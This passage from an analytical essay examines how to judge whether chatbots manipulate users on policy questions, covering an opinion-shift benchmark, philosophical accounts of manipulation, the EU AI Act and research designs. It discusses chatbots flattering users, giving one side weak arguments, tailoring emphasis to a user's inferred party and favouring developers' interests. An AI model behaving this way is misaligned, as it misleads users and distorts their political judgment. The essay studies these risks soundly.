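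Such a pull isn't necessarily bad. Educated people may hold some of their views because they know more, and others because of their interests or the company they keep. But a chatbot would score equally well on the benchmark for passing on either kind. Researchers could test for a shared pull by comparing graduates' and non-graduates' opinions of each proposal before any discussion. If the association between the polls and the chatbots disappeared once they allowed for that difference, a shared pull would be the likely explanation. If the association remained, the case for the benchmark would be much stronger.

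### Old polls and missing topics

The polls date from 2019 to 2023, and some of the arguments have changed since. When the Dallas participants considered giving every adult $1,000 a month, the federal government had not yet sent most Americans pandemic cash payments. Views on chatbots from 2023 may have become outdated even faster. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge the problem and left out immigration and some other issues because the relevant information had changed too much.

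That was a sensible precaution, but it removed the subject on which the Dallas poll had one of its largest effects, so the experiment did not test whether a chatbot would have a similar effect. The benchmark may be least usable on the subjects where people most want one, because events often move fastest on those subjects.

The participants also differed. Poll organizers recruited random samples, while the chatbot users were paid volunteers who roughly matched the population in sex, age and ethnicity. This difference is more likely to have weakened the association than created it. But it could help explain the partisan gap if people who attend deliberative polls are unusually open to persuasion.

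Kroner Dale and colleagues raise a more basic worry, that a different random sample might have reached different conclusions in its own poll. Their central claim is that a chatbot should influence a person much as a deliberative poll would have influenced that same person. The data can't test this claim about individuals because nobody took part in both. They show only whether two groups moved in similar directions on average.

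### An alarm, not a target

For these reasons the benchmark is more useful for detecting possible problems than for certifying that a model is safe. If chatbots consistently moved people the opposite way from deliberative polls, that would need explaining. Kroner Dale and colleagues want developers to use it in roughly this way. They don't regard a perfect correlation as ideal, but they consider a zero or negative correlation a cause for concern. They would like developers to report the results when they release new models.

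They also warn developers, with good reason, not to train models to match the polls. Training a model to reproduce the Dallas results would reward it for talking Democrats out of supporting the newborns' bond by whatever means worked, which is the kind of steering the benchmark is meant to detect. The model would also learn the polls' mistakes. Hewitt and colleagues note that a chatbot might provide information the poll's experts had left out and rightly move people the other way, so they recommend investigating large differences one by one.

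Even when used only as a warning sign, a correlation across dozens of proposals can miss a problem with one of them. If a developer trained its chatbot to defend the use of people's past conversations without their knowledge, the change in that one answer would barely affect the correlation. Hewitt and colleagues say that differences that benefit a model's developer deserve particular concern. Finding them requires looking at individual proposals, with many more than 43 people per model.

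That would be expensive, so Kroner Dale and colleagues plan to use simulated users instead of people. They would check the simulation against human data and run a real experiment only when the simulation shows something unusual. But *Can LLMs deliberate?* found that opinions in simulated groups of language models spread further apart during deliberation, even though the discussions were of high quality, while opinions in human groups converged. Those models were talking to each other rather than playing chatbot users, but a simulation that gets the spread of opinion wrong would be no help with the result that most needs explaining.

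### Default behavior and instructed balance

The experiment gave the six models no instruction to be balanced, so it tested their default behavior. That behavior already reflects their developers' training, which in some cases aims at a form of even-handedness. The experiment didn't compare the models with one that lacked such training or one that was explicitly told to present both sides. The result therefore can't show whether a policy of even-handedness makes a chatbot's influence more like that of a deliberative poll.

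It might even have the opposite effect on the score. In Aldahoul and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot told to present both sides produced no detectable shift in average opinion. If a balanced chatbot also left average opinion unchanged on these 65 proposals, its shifts would have little association with those in the polls, which Kroner Dale and colleagues would consider a cause for concern. The balanced video in Tanzania would have scored badly for the same reason.

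## When a change of opinion counts as manipulation

Most people would object if a chatbot manipulated them into supporting offshore wind, even if a deliberative poll would have produced the same support. It is hard to say exactly what they would be objecting to, because philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Philosophers usually distinguish it from rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and from coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. A chatbot that answers questions about energy policy can hardly coerce anyone, but it doesn't necessarily manipulate people whenever it does something other than reason with them. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) points out that people dress up for job interviews to make an impression that one day's clothes can't justify, and that it would be odd to call this manipulation.

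### Four accounts of manipulation

Many definitions start from the idea that manipulation gets around a person's reasoning. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2015) regards influence as manipulative insofar as it fails to "sufficiently engage" people's ability to reflect on a choice. Subliminal advertising would clearly qualify, unlike a sign warning drivers about deer. Manipulation doesn't require a lie, as in Sunstein's example of a television scene where an advertising man sells a slide projector by making his clients long for a happier past.

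In *The Ethics of Nudge*, the philosopher Luc Bovens (2008) raises a similar worry about nudges, which steer people by changing how a choice appears to them. A school cafeteria can get students to eat better by putting healthy food at eye level. Bovens argues that students who respond to this aren't fully in control of what they do, because they wouldn't regard a dish's position as a reason to eat it.

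Definitions of this kind are difficult to apply because people's feelings often lead them to change their minds without anyone manipulating them. Someone who appeals to the Golden Rule may ask a listener to imagine being deported, which affects the listener's feelings more than their knowledge of the facts. The stories about undocumented relatives at the Dallas poll may have had a similar effect. Sunstein's word "sufficiently" allows for such appeals, but we still have to decide which ones are fair, which is close to the question we wanted the definition to answer.

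Bovens also observes that the mechanisms behind nudges typically "work better in the dark." People buying a new car will often add an expensive radio that they would never buy the next day, but they try to be more consistent when someone points this out. Perhaps the real problem is concealment. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in their decision-making.

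The three also imagine two groups of friends. One group openly tempts a martini lover to drink. The other knows that she worries about her weight, and secretly agrees to post articles about the calories in alcohol where she will see them. They think only the second group manipulates her, even though she ends up making a better decision by her own standards. The example works even if the articles are true, so accurate information can be a means of manipulation too.

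When teenagers press a friend to smoke, though, everyone knows what they want and how they are trying to get it. Susser and his colleagues would say that the friend either can't resist, which makes the pressure coercion, or can resist and acts on a bad reason. That seems to stretch the word "coercion" a long way. The philosopher Michael Klenk concludes in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation is sometimes overt.

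Another approach treats manipulation as trickery. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) sets out ideals for people's beliefs, desires and emotions. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the decision. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these ideals, as Iago does when he makes Othello jealous without cause. The standard is the manipulator's own ideals, so a campaigner who overstates crime to frighten voters manipulates them if he knows he is overstating it, but not if he sincerely believes what he says.

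Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, offers a counterexample from politics. A politician who cares nothing about the environment finds that voters do care, so she gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins office. Klenk thinks she has manipulated them, even though the conclusion they accepted is true. A defender of the trickery account could reply that she misled them about herself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle widened his account in 2025 to cover giving in to pressure against one's better judgment. This may explain the case of the teenagers, but the politician's voters don't act against their better judgment.

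Klenk's own test is, roughly, whether the influencer would have chosen a different method if the one they used had not helped the other person see reasons. The politician fails this test if she would have used empty slogans whenever those won more votes. Klenk at first called this failure carelessness, but he now calls it indifference because, as he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, "carelessness" made people think of someone lazy, when many manipulators plan with great care.

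Klenk's definition implies that the candidate in her interview suit manipulates the panel, since she chose the suit to impress them and would have worn it whether or not it told them anything relevant to the job. Klenk could accept this, because he thinks that lovers and parents often manipulate people innocently, but then calling something manipulation is not much of a criticism. Taken literally, his full definition would even count a sincere teacher as manipulative when her explanation fails, because it treats influence as non-manipulative only if the method actually reveals reasons.

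Some philosophers have given up on finding a single definition of manipulation. Sunstein doubts that a precise one exists, though he has proposed a legal right against some forms of manipulation. He said in the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026) that AI, algorithms and social media have brought a particular capacity to manipulate people. Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes it is better to identify the feature of an influence that people object to and ask whether it is a problem.

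Most philosophers also deny that manipulation is always wrong. For example, an interrogator may well be right to manipulate a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. There is rarely a comparable justification for manipulating someone in a conversation about tax policy.

### Persuasion by AI and European law

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, take an approach close to the one Barnhill recommends. They distinguish two kinds of output likely to shape, reinforce or change what people believe, prefer or do. Rationally persuasive output gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage people's decision-making.

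This definition of manipulative output doesn't mention intention, so it can be applied to a chatbot without establishing what the chatbot intended. It also covers output that only strengthens an opinion someone already had.

El-Sayed and colleagues separate harm done by the process of influence from harm done by its outcome. Rational persuasion is harmless as a process, but its outcome can still be harmful. For example, someone may follow good advice to give a child a nutritious meal when neither they nor the adviser knows about the child's allergy. In practice, rational and manipulative persuasion often occur together. A fitness coach may cite solid evidence about exercise and also shame a client about their body.

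They rank the ways a chatbot might persuade people by the risk of harm from the process itself. Deception and tactics such as fearmongering rank highest. Building rapport, which includes sycophancy, and altering how a choice appears, which includes cherry-picking, rank in the middle. Personalization ranks lowest, since there is nothing wrong with telling a hurried traveler that the train is fast and an environmentally conscious one that it is clean. They concede that the order is "not an exact science."

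The low ranking of personalization seems too lenient for political questions. El-Sayed and colleagues themselves describe an assistant that learns a user doubts human-caused climate change and then shows them less material that contradicts this view. Such a user most needs the material the assistant leaves out.

European law forbids much less than these definitions cover. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans an AI system on this ground only if it meets several conditions together:

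- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These techniques aim to distort people's behavior materially, or have that effect. They do so by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban can apply even if a company did not intend the harm. The European Commission's guidelines, published the same month, confirm that all the conditions must be met for the ban to apply, and they exclude lawful persuasion from it. They describe persuasion as open and respectful of people's autonomy, and allow it to appeal to emotion as well as reason.

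A changed opinion about a carbon tax isn't yet a decision. A vote is a decision, but it would be very difficult to show that voting for a particular party had caused significant harm. A chatbot that tricked people into missing an election would be a more plausible violation. The ban therefore offers little guidance on most political conversations, and a chatbot could manipulate its users on all four philosophical accounts without breaking it.

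### Five conversations about policy

The table compares the accounts using particular answers. Noggle's and Klenk's accounts both depend on the influencer's aims or choices, and it is unclear whether a chatbot has aims in the sense they need. The table therefore applies these two accounts to the company that trained the chatbot.

| What the chatbot does | Bypassing reason | Hidden influence | Trickery | Indifference |
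|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives accurate arguments on both sides of a carbon tax, and the user changes their mind | No | No | No | Only if the company didn't care whether answers helped people see reasons |
| Gives both sides of rent control, but only weak arguments against it | Arguably | Yes, if the company hid its purpose | If deliberate | If the company didn't care |
| Emphasizes whatever suits the party it infers the user supports | Unclear | Probably, if users can't easily notice | If it aims to give a false picture | Depends on why it adapts |
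| Flatters the user's existing view on immigration | Yes | Not if the flattery is obvious | If it aims to make the user overconfident | Yes, if the aim is only to please |
| Presents the safety of vaccines as an open question | Unclear | Yes, if the company hid its purpose | If deliberate | If the company didn't care |

On all of these accounts, giving someone accurate arguments on both sides is not normally manipulation, even if it changes their mind. Only Klenk's leaves some doubt, because a company that would have trained its chatbot to write one-sided answers if users had preferred them resembles his politician. Two companies could then produce the same answer word for word, and only one of them would be manipulating the reader. This may be a fair criticism of the company, but it gives the reader no reason to object to the answer.

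Giving one side only weak arguments is harder to judge, because readers can't assess arguments they never see. Sunstein sees little to object to when an institution simply gives people facts, except when a disclosure fixes attention on one aspect of many, such as a label announcing that food contains genetically modified ingredients. A strong case for rent control beside a weak case against it could mislead people in a similar way. If the company planned this, it would be trickery, since readers would wrongly conclude that opponents have no better arguments. If the weak arguments came from gaps in the training text, then under Noggle's original account they would be an honest error.

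When a chatbot varies its emphasis with the user's party, as the Princeton audit found ChatGPT does slightly, the most obvious problem is concealment. Few users know that someone else would have got a different answer to the same question. Whether this is manipulation on the other accounts depends more on why the chatbot adapts. It might be helping users find the considerations that matter most to them, or it might be giving them whatever they are likely to approve of.

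Flattery comes closest to counting as manipulation under every account. The only exception is obvious flattery, which the hidden-influence account excludes. If a chatbot calls a user's view of immigration unusually perceptive, the compliment is no reason to hold that view, and it may leave the user more confident than the evidence warrants. The user's position may not change, so checking only for changes of opinion would miss this kind of manipulation.

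The experiments on false balance showed that presenting a settled question as open misinforms people, but misinformed people have not necessarily been manipulated. A company that knows the evidence on vaccines but has its chatbot present both sides to avoid annoying customers is indifferent in Klenk's sense and probably tricking people in Noggle's. A chatbot that misjudges which questions are open has only made a mistake. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition could cover both cases, because it requires only that the output misrepresent information in ways likely to damage people's decisions.

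The two accounts therefore disagree most about influence that nobody intended. Many of the slants researchers have found in chatbots could be by-products of training. Under Noggle's original account, such by-products are not manipulation, but under Klenk's they can be if the company didn't care whether its chatbot helped people see reasons. Asking whether a company cared about this seems more useful than asking what it intended, because the company can find out how its chatbot's answers affect people.

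### Shifts in one direction

Someone might argue that a chatbot must be manipulating people if it moves most of them toward the same side, because honest arguments for both sides ought to roughly cancel out. On this view, a company whose product keeps pushing people one way should explain why.

But good reasons can move everyone the same way, as with a briefing. Sunstein gives the example of a passenger who warns a driver about an imminent crash. Nearly every driver would brake, and nobody would call that manipulation. None of the four accounts mentions the direction in which people move. If they did, the Dallas organizers would count as manipulators on immigration just because opinion there shifted so far.

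The argument is stronger when it concerns a pattern. If a chatbot moved people toward views that served its developer's commercial interests on one question after another, it would become less and less plausible that good arguments explained the changes. Even then, the pattern would be a reason to look for manipulation, not proof of it.

### Disclosure and balance

A company might defend its chatbot by pointing out that the chatbot presents both sides and that the company tells users how it works. Together, these practices seem to rule out both hidden influence, which requires concealment, and trickery, which requires a false impression.

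Bovens's work on nudges suggests why disclosure may not be enough. He distinguishes being open about a type of influence from being open about each instance of it. A government could announce that it will put subliminal images in television programs to improve people's diets, but viewers still couldn't notice any particular image. If a cafeteria puts healthy food at eye level, a watchful student can see that it has done so. Bovens asks only that a watchful person be able, in principle, to spot each use of the technique. He doesn't ask for a sign explaining the arrangement, which might stop it from working.

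A notice that a chatbot remembers past conversations resembles the government's announcement. To see how memory has affected a particular answer, a user would have to compare it with the answer they would have got without it. They can turn memory off and ask again, so the influence is less hidden than a subliminal image. But answers to the same question vary anyway, so comparing two of them would reveal little. By Bovens's standard, this kind of personalization falls between the cafeteria and the subliminal image, probably nearer the image.

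Balance doesn't make up for the weakness of disclosure. A chatbot can include both sides but choose poor arguments for one of them, or it can set out the debate over rent control fairly and then praise the user for having been right all along.

The company could fairly say that some influence is unavoidable, since any answer has to put one argument first, but this doesn't excuse choosing an order because it favors one side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defense of nudges with the example of a man on a crowded subway train. He can't help bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door. The organizers of South Korea's poll on nuclear reactors avoided the problem by reversing the order in half the copies, and a chatbot could do the same.

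### Influence on millions

None of the four accounts depends on how many people someone influences. Yet a slight slant that nobody would mind in a friend may seem objectionable in a chatbot that talks to millions of people. If a chatbot made each voter who consulted it 1 percentage point more likely to support a ballot measure, the effect would hardly matter in a single conversation, but among 10 million voters it would add about 100,000 votes. If each voter had instead consulted a different friend, and the friends had leaned one way or the other at random with the same strength, their influences would mostly have cancelled out, typically changing the expected total by only about 30 votes.

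One of the main worries about chatbots, according to Hewitt and colleagues, is that a widespread bias could shift the balance of political support undemocratically. Competition between companies might not prevent this, since the six models in the study had similar effects on opinion. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that human reviewers check only a small fraction of conversations. Badouard (2026), in *« IA, dis-moi pour qui voter »*, reports that in laboratory experiments chatbots influence people mainly through how they select and present information. A company can change how its chatbot does this for all users at once.

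The best reply is that honest persuasion doesn't become manipulation by reaching many people. An official voter guide may change a million minds, and if its arguments are sound, it is better for more people to read it. The effect may also be smaller than the calculated 100,000 votes. Badouard recalls that sociologists since Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld in the 1950s have found that the media's influence is limited and mostly indirect, because people tend to adopt the views of those close to them. Some voters might change their minds again after talking to their families, though this is less likely if their families consulted the same chatbot.

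This reply answers the worry about manipulation but leaves an objection about power. A company that could move 100,000 votes by adjusting its training would have an influence that no friend has, and voters would not have agreed to give it that influence. That would be worrying even if the company used only good arguments. Scale also affects how much care we can reasonably expect. We should work harder to prevent a mistake in a textbook than the same mistake in a letter, and a company with millions of users has less excuse for not checking its chatbot for slant.

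### Evidence about the process

Surveys before and after a conversation can show that a chatbot changed people's opinions, and whether the change is big enough to be worth investigating. However large the sample or good the control group, opinion data can't settle whether the change was manipulation, because the four accounts of manipulation depend on how people reasoned, what they could notice, whether their picture of the debate was accurate, and why the company chose that way of answering.

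Researchers could test whether users reasoned their way to a new opinion by giving some of them sound arguments and others flawed ones, all in the same confident tone. If both groups changed their opinions equally, the quality of the arguments could not have mattered much. Asking people to explain their new view would be easier but less reliable, since they may invent reasons afterward.

To test for hidden influence, researchers could tell users how the chatbot chose its emphasis, show them the answer that someone from the other party received, and then ask for their opinion again. Bovens's car buyers reconsidered when someone explained what had influenced them. Sunstein says a justified feeling of betrayal afterward is often the distinguishing mark of manipulation, so it would be reassuring if most users kept their new opinions after reading the explanation. The other party's answer might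 itself persuade some people, so the researchers would also need a group that saw it without the explanation.

Researchers need the conversations themselves to check for trickery. People who know the subject and disagree about it could read a sample and mark false claims and missing arguments, much as a committee vets a briefing. Researchers could also ask users to state the best case against their own view and estimate how far experts agree. If users had read both sides and still couldn't name a serious objection to their view, the chatbot's balance would look superficial.

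Evidence of indifference would have to come largely from the company. Its records could show which answers it rewarded in training, and whether it kept a change that made users happier but less well informed. Klenk proposes testing whether an influencer chooses a method because it reveals reasons. This test should be easier to run on a chatbot than on a person, because researchers can repeat the same conversation many times. They could simulate users who would enjoy praise but need to hear an objection, and count how often the chatbot raises it.

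Even clear evidence of manipulation would not show that users had lost control of their own opinions. Klenk and Hancock argue in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that someone can be the target of manipulation and remain fully autonomous, so a claim that a technology reduces people's autonomy needs separate evidence. Outside researchers can gather much of the evidence using volunteers and published models, but only chatbot companies can supply the training records and most of the real conversations.
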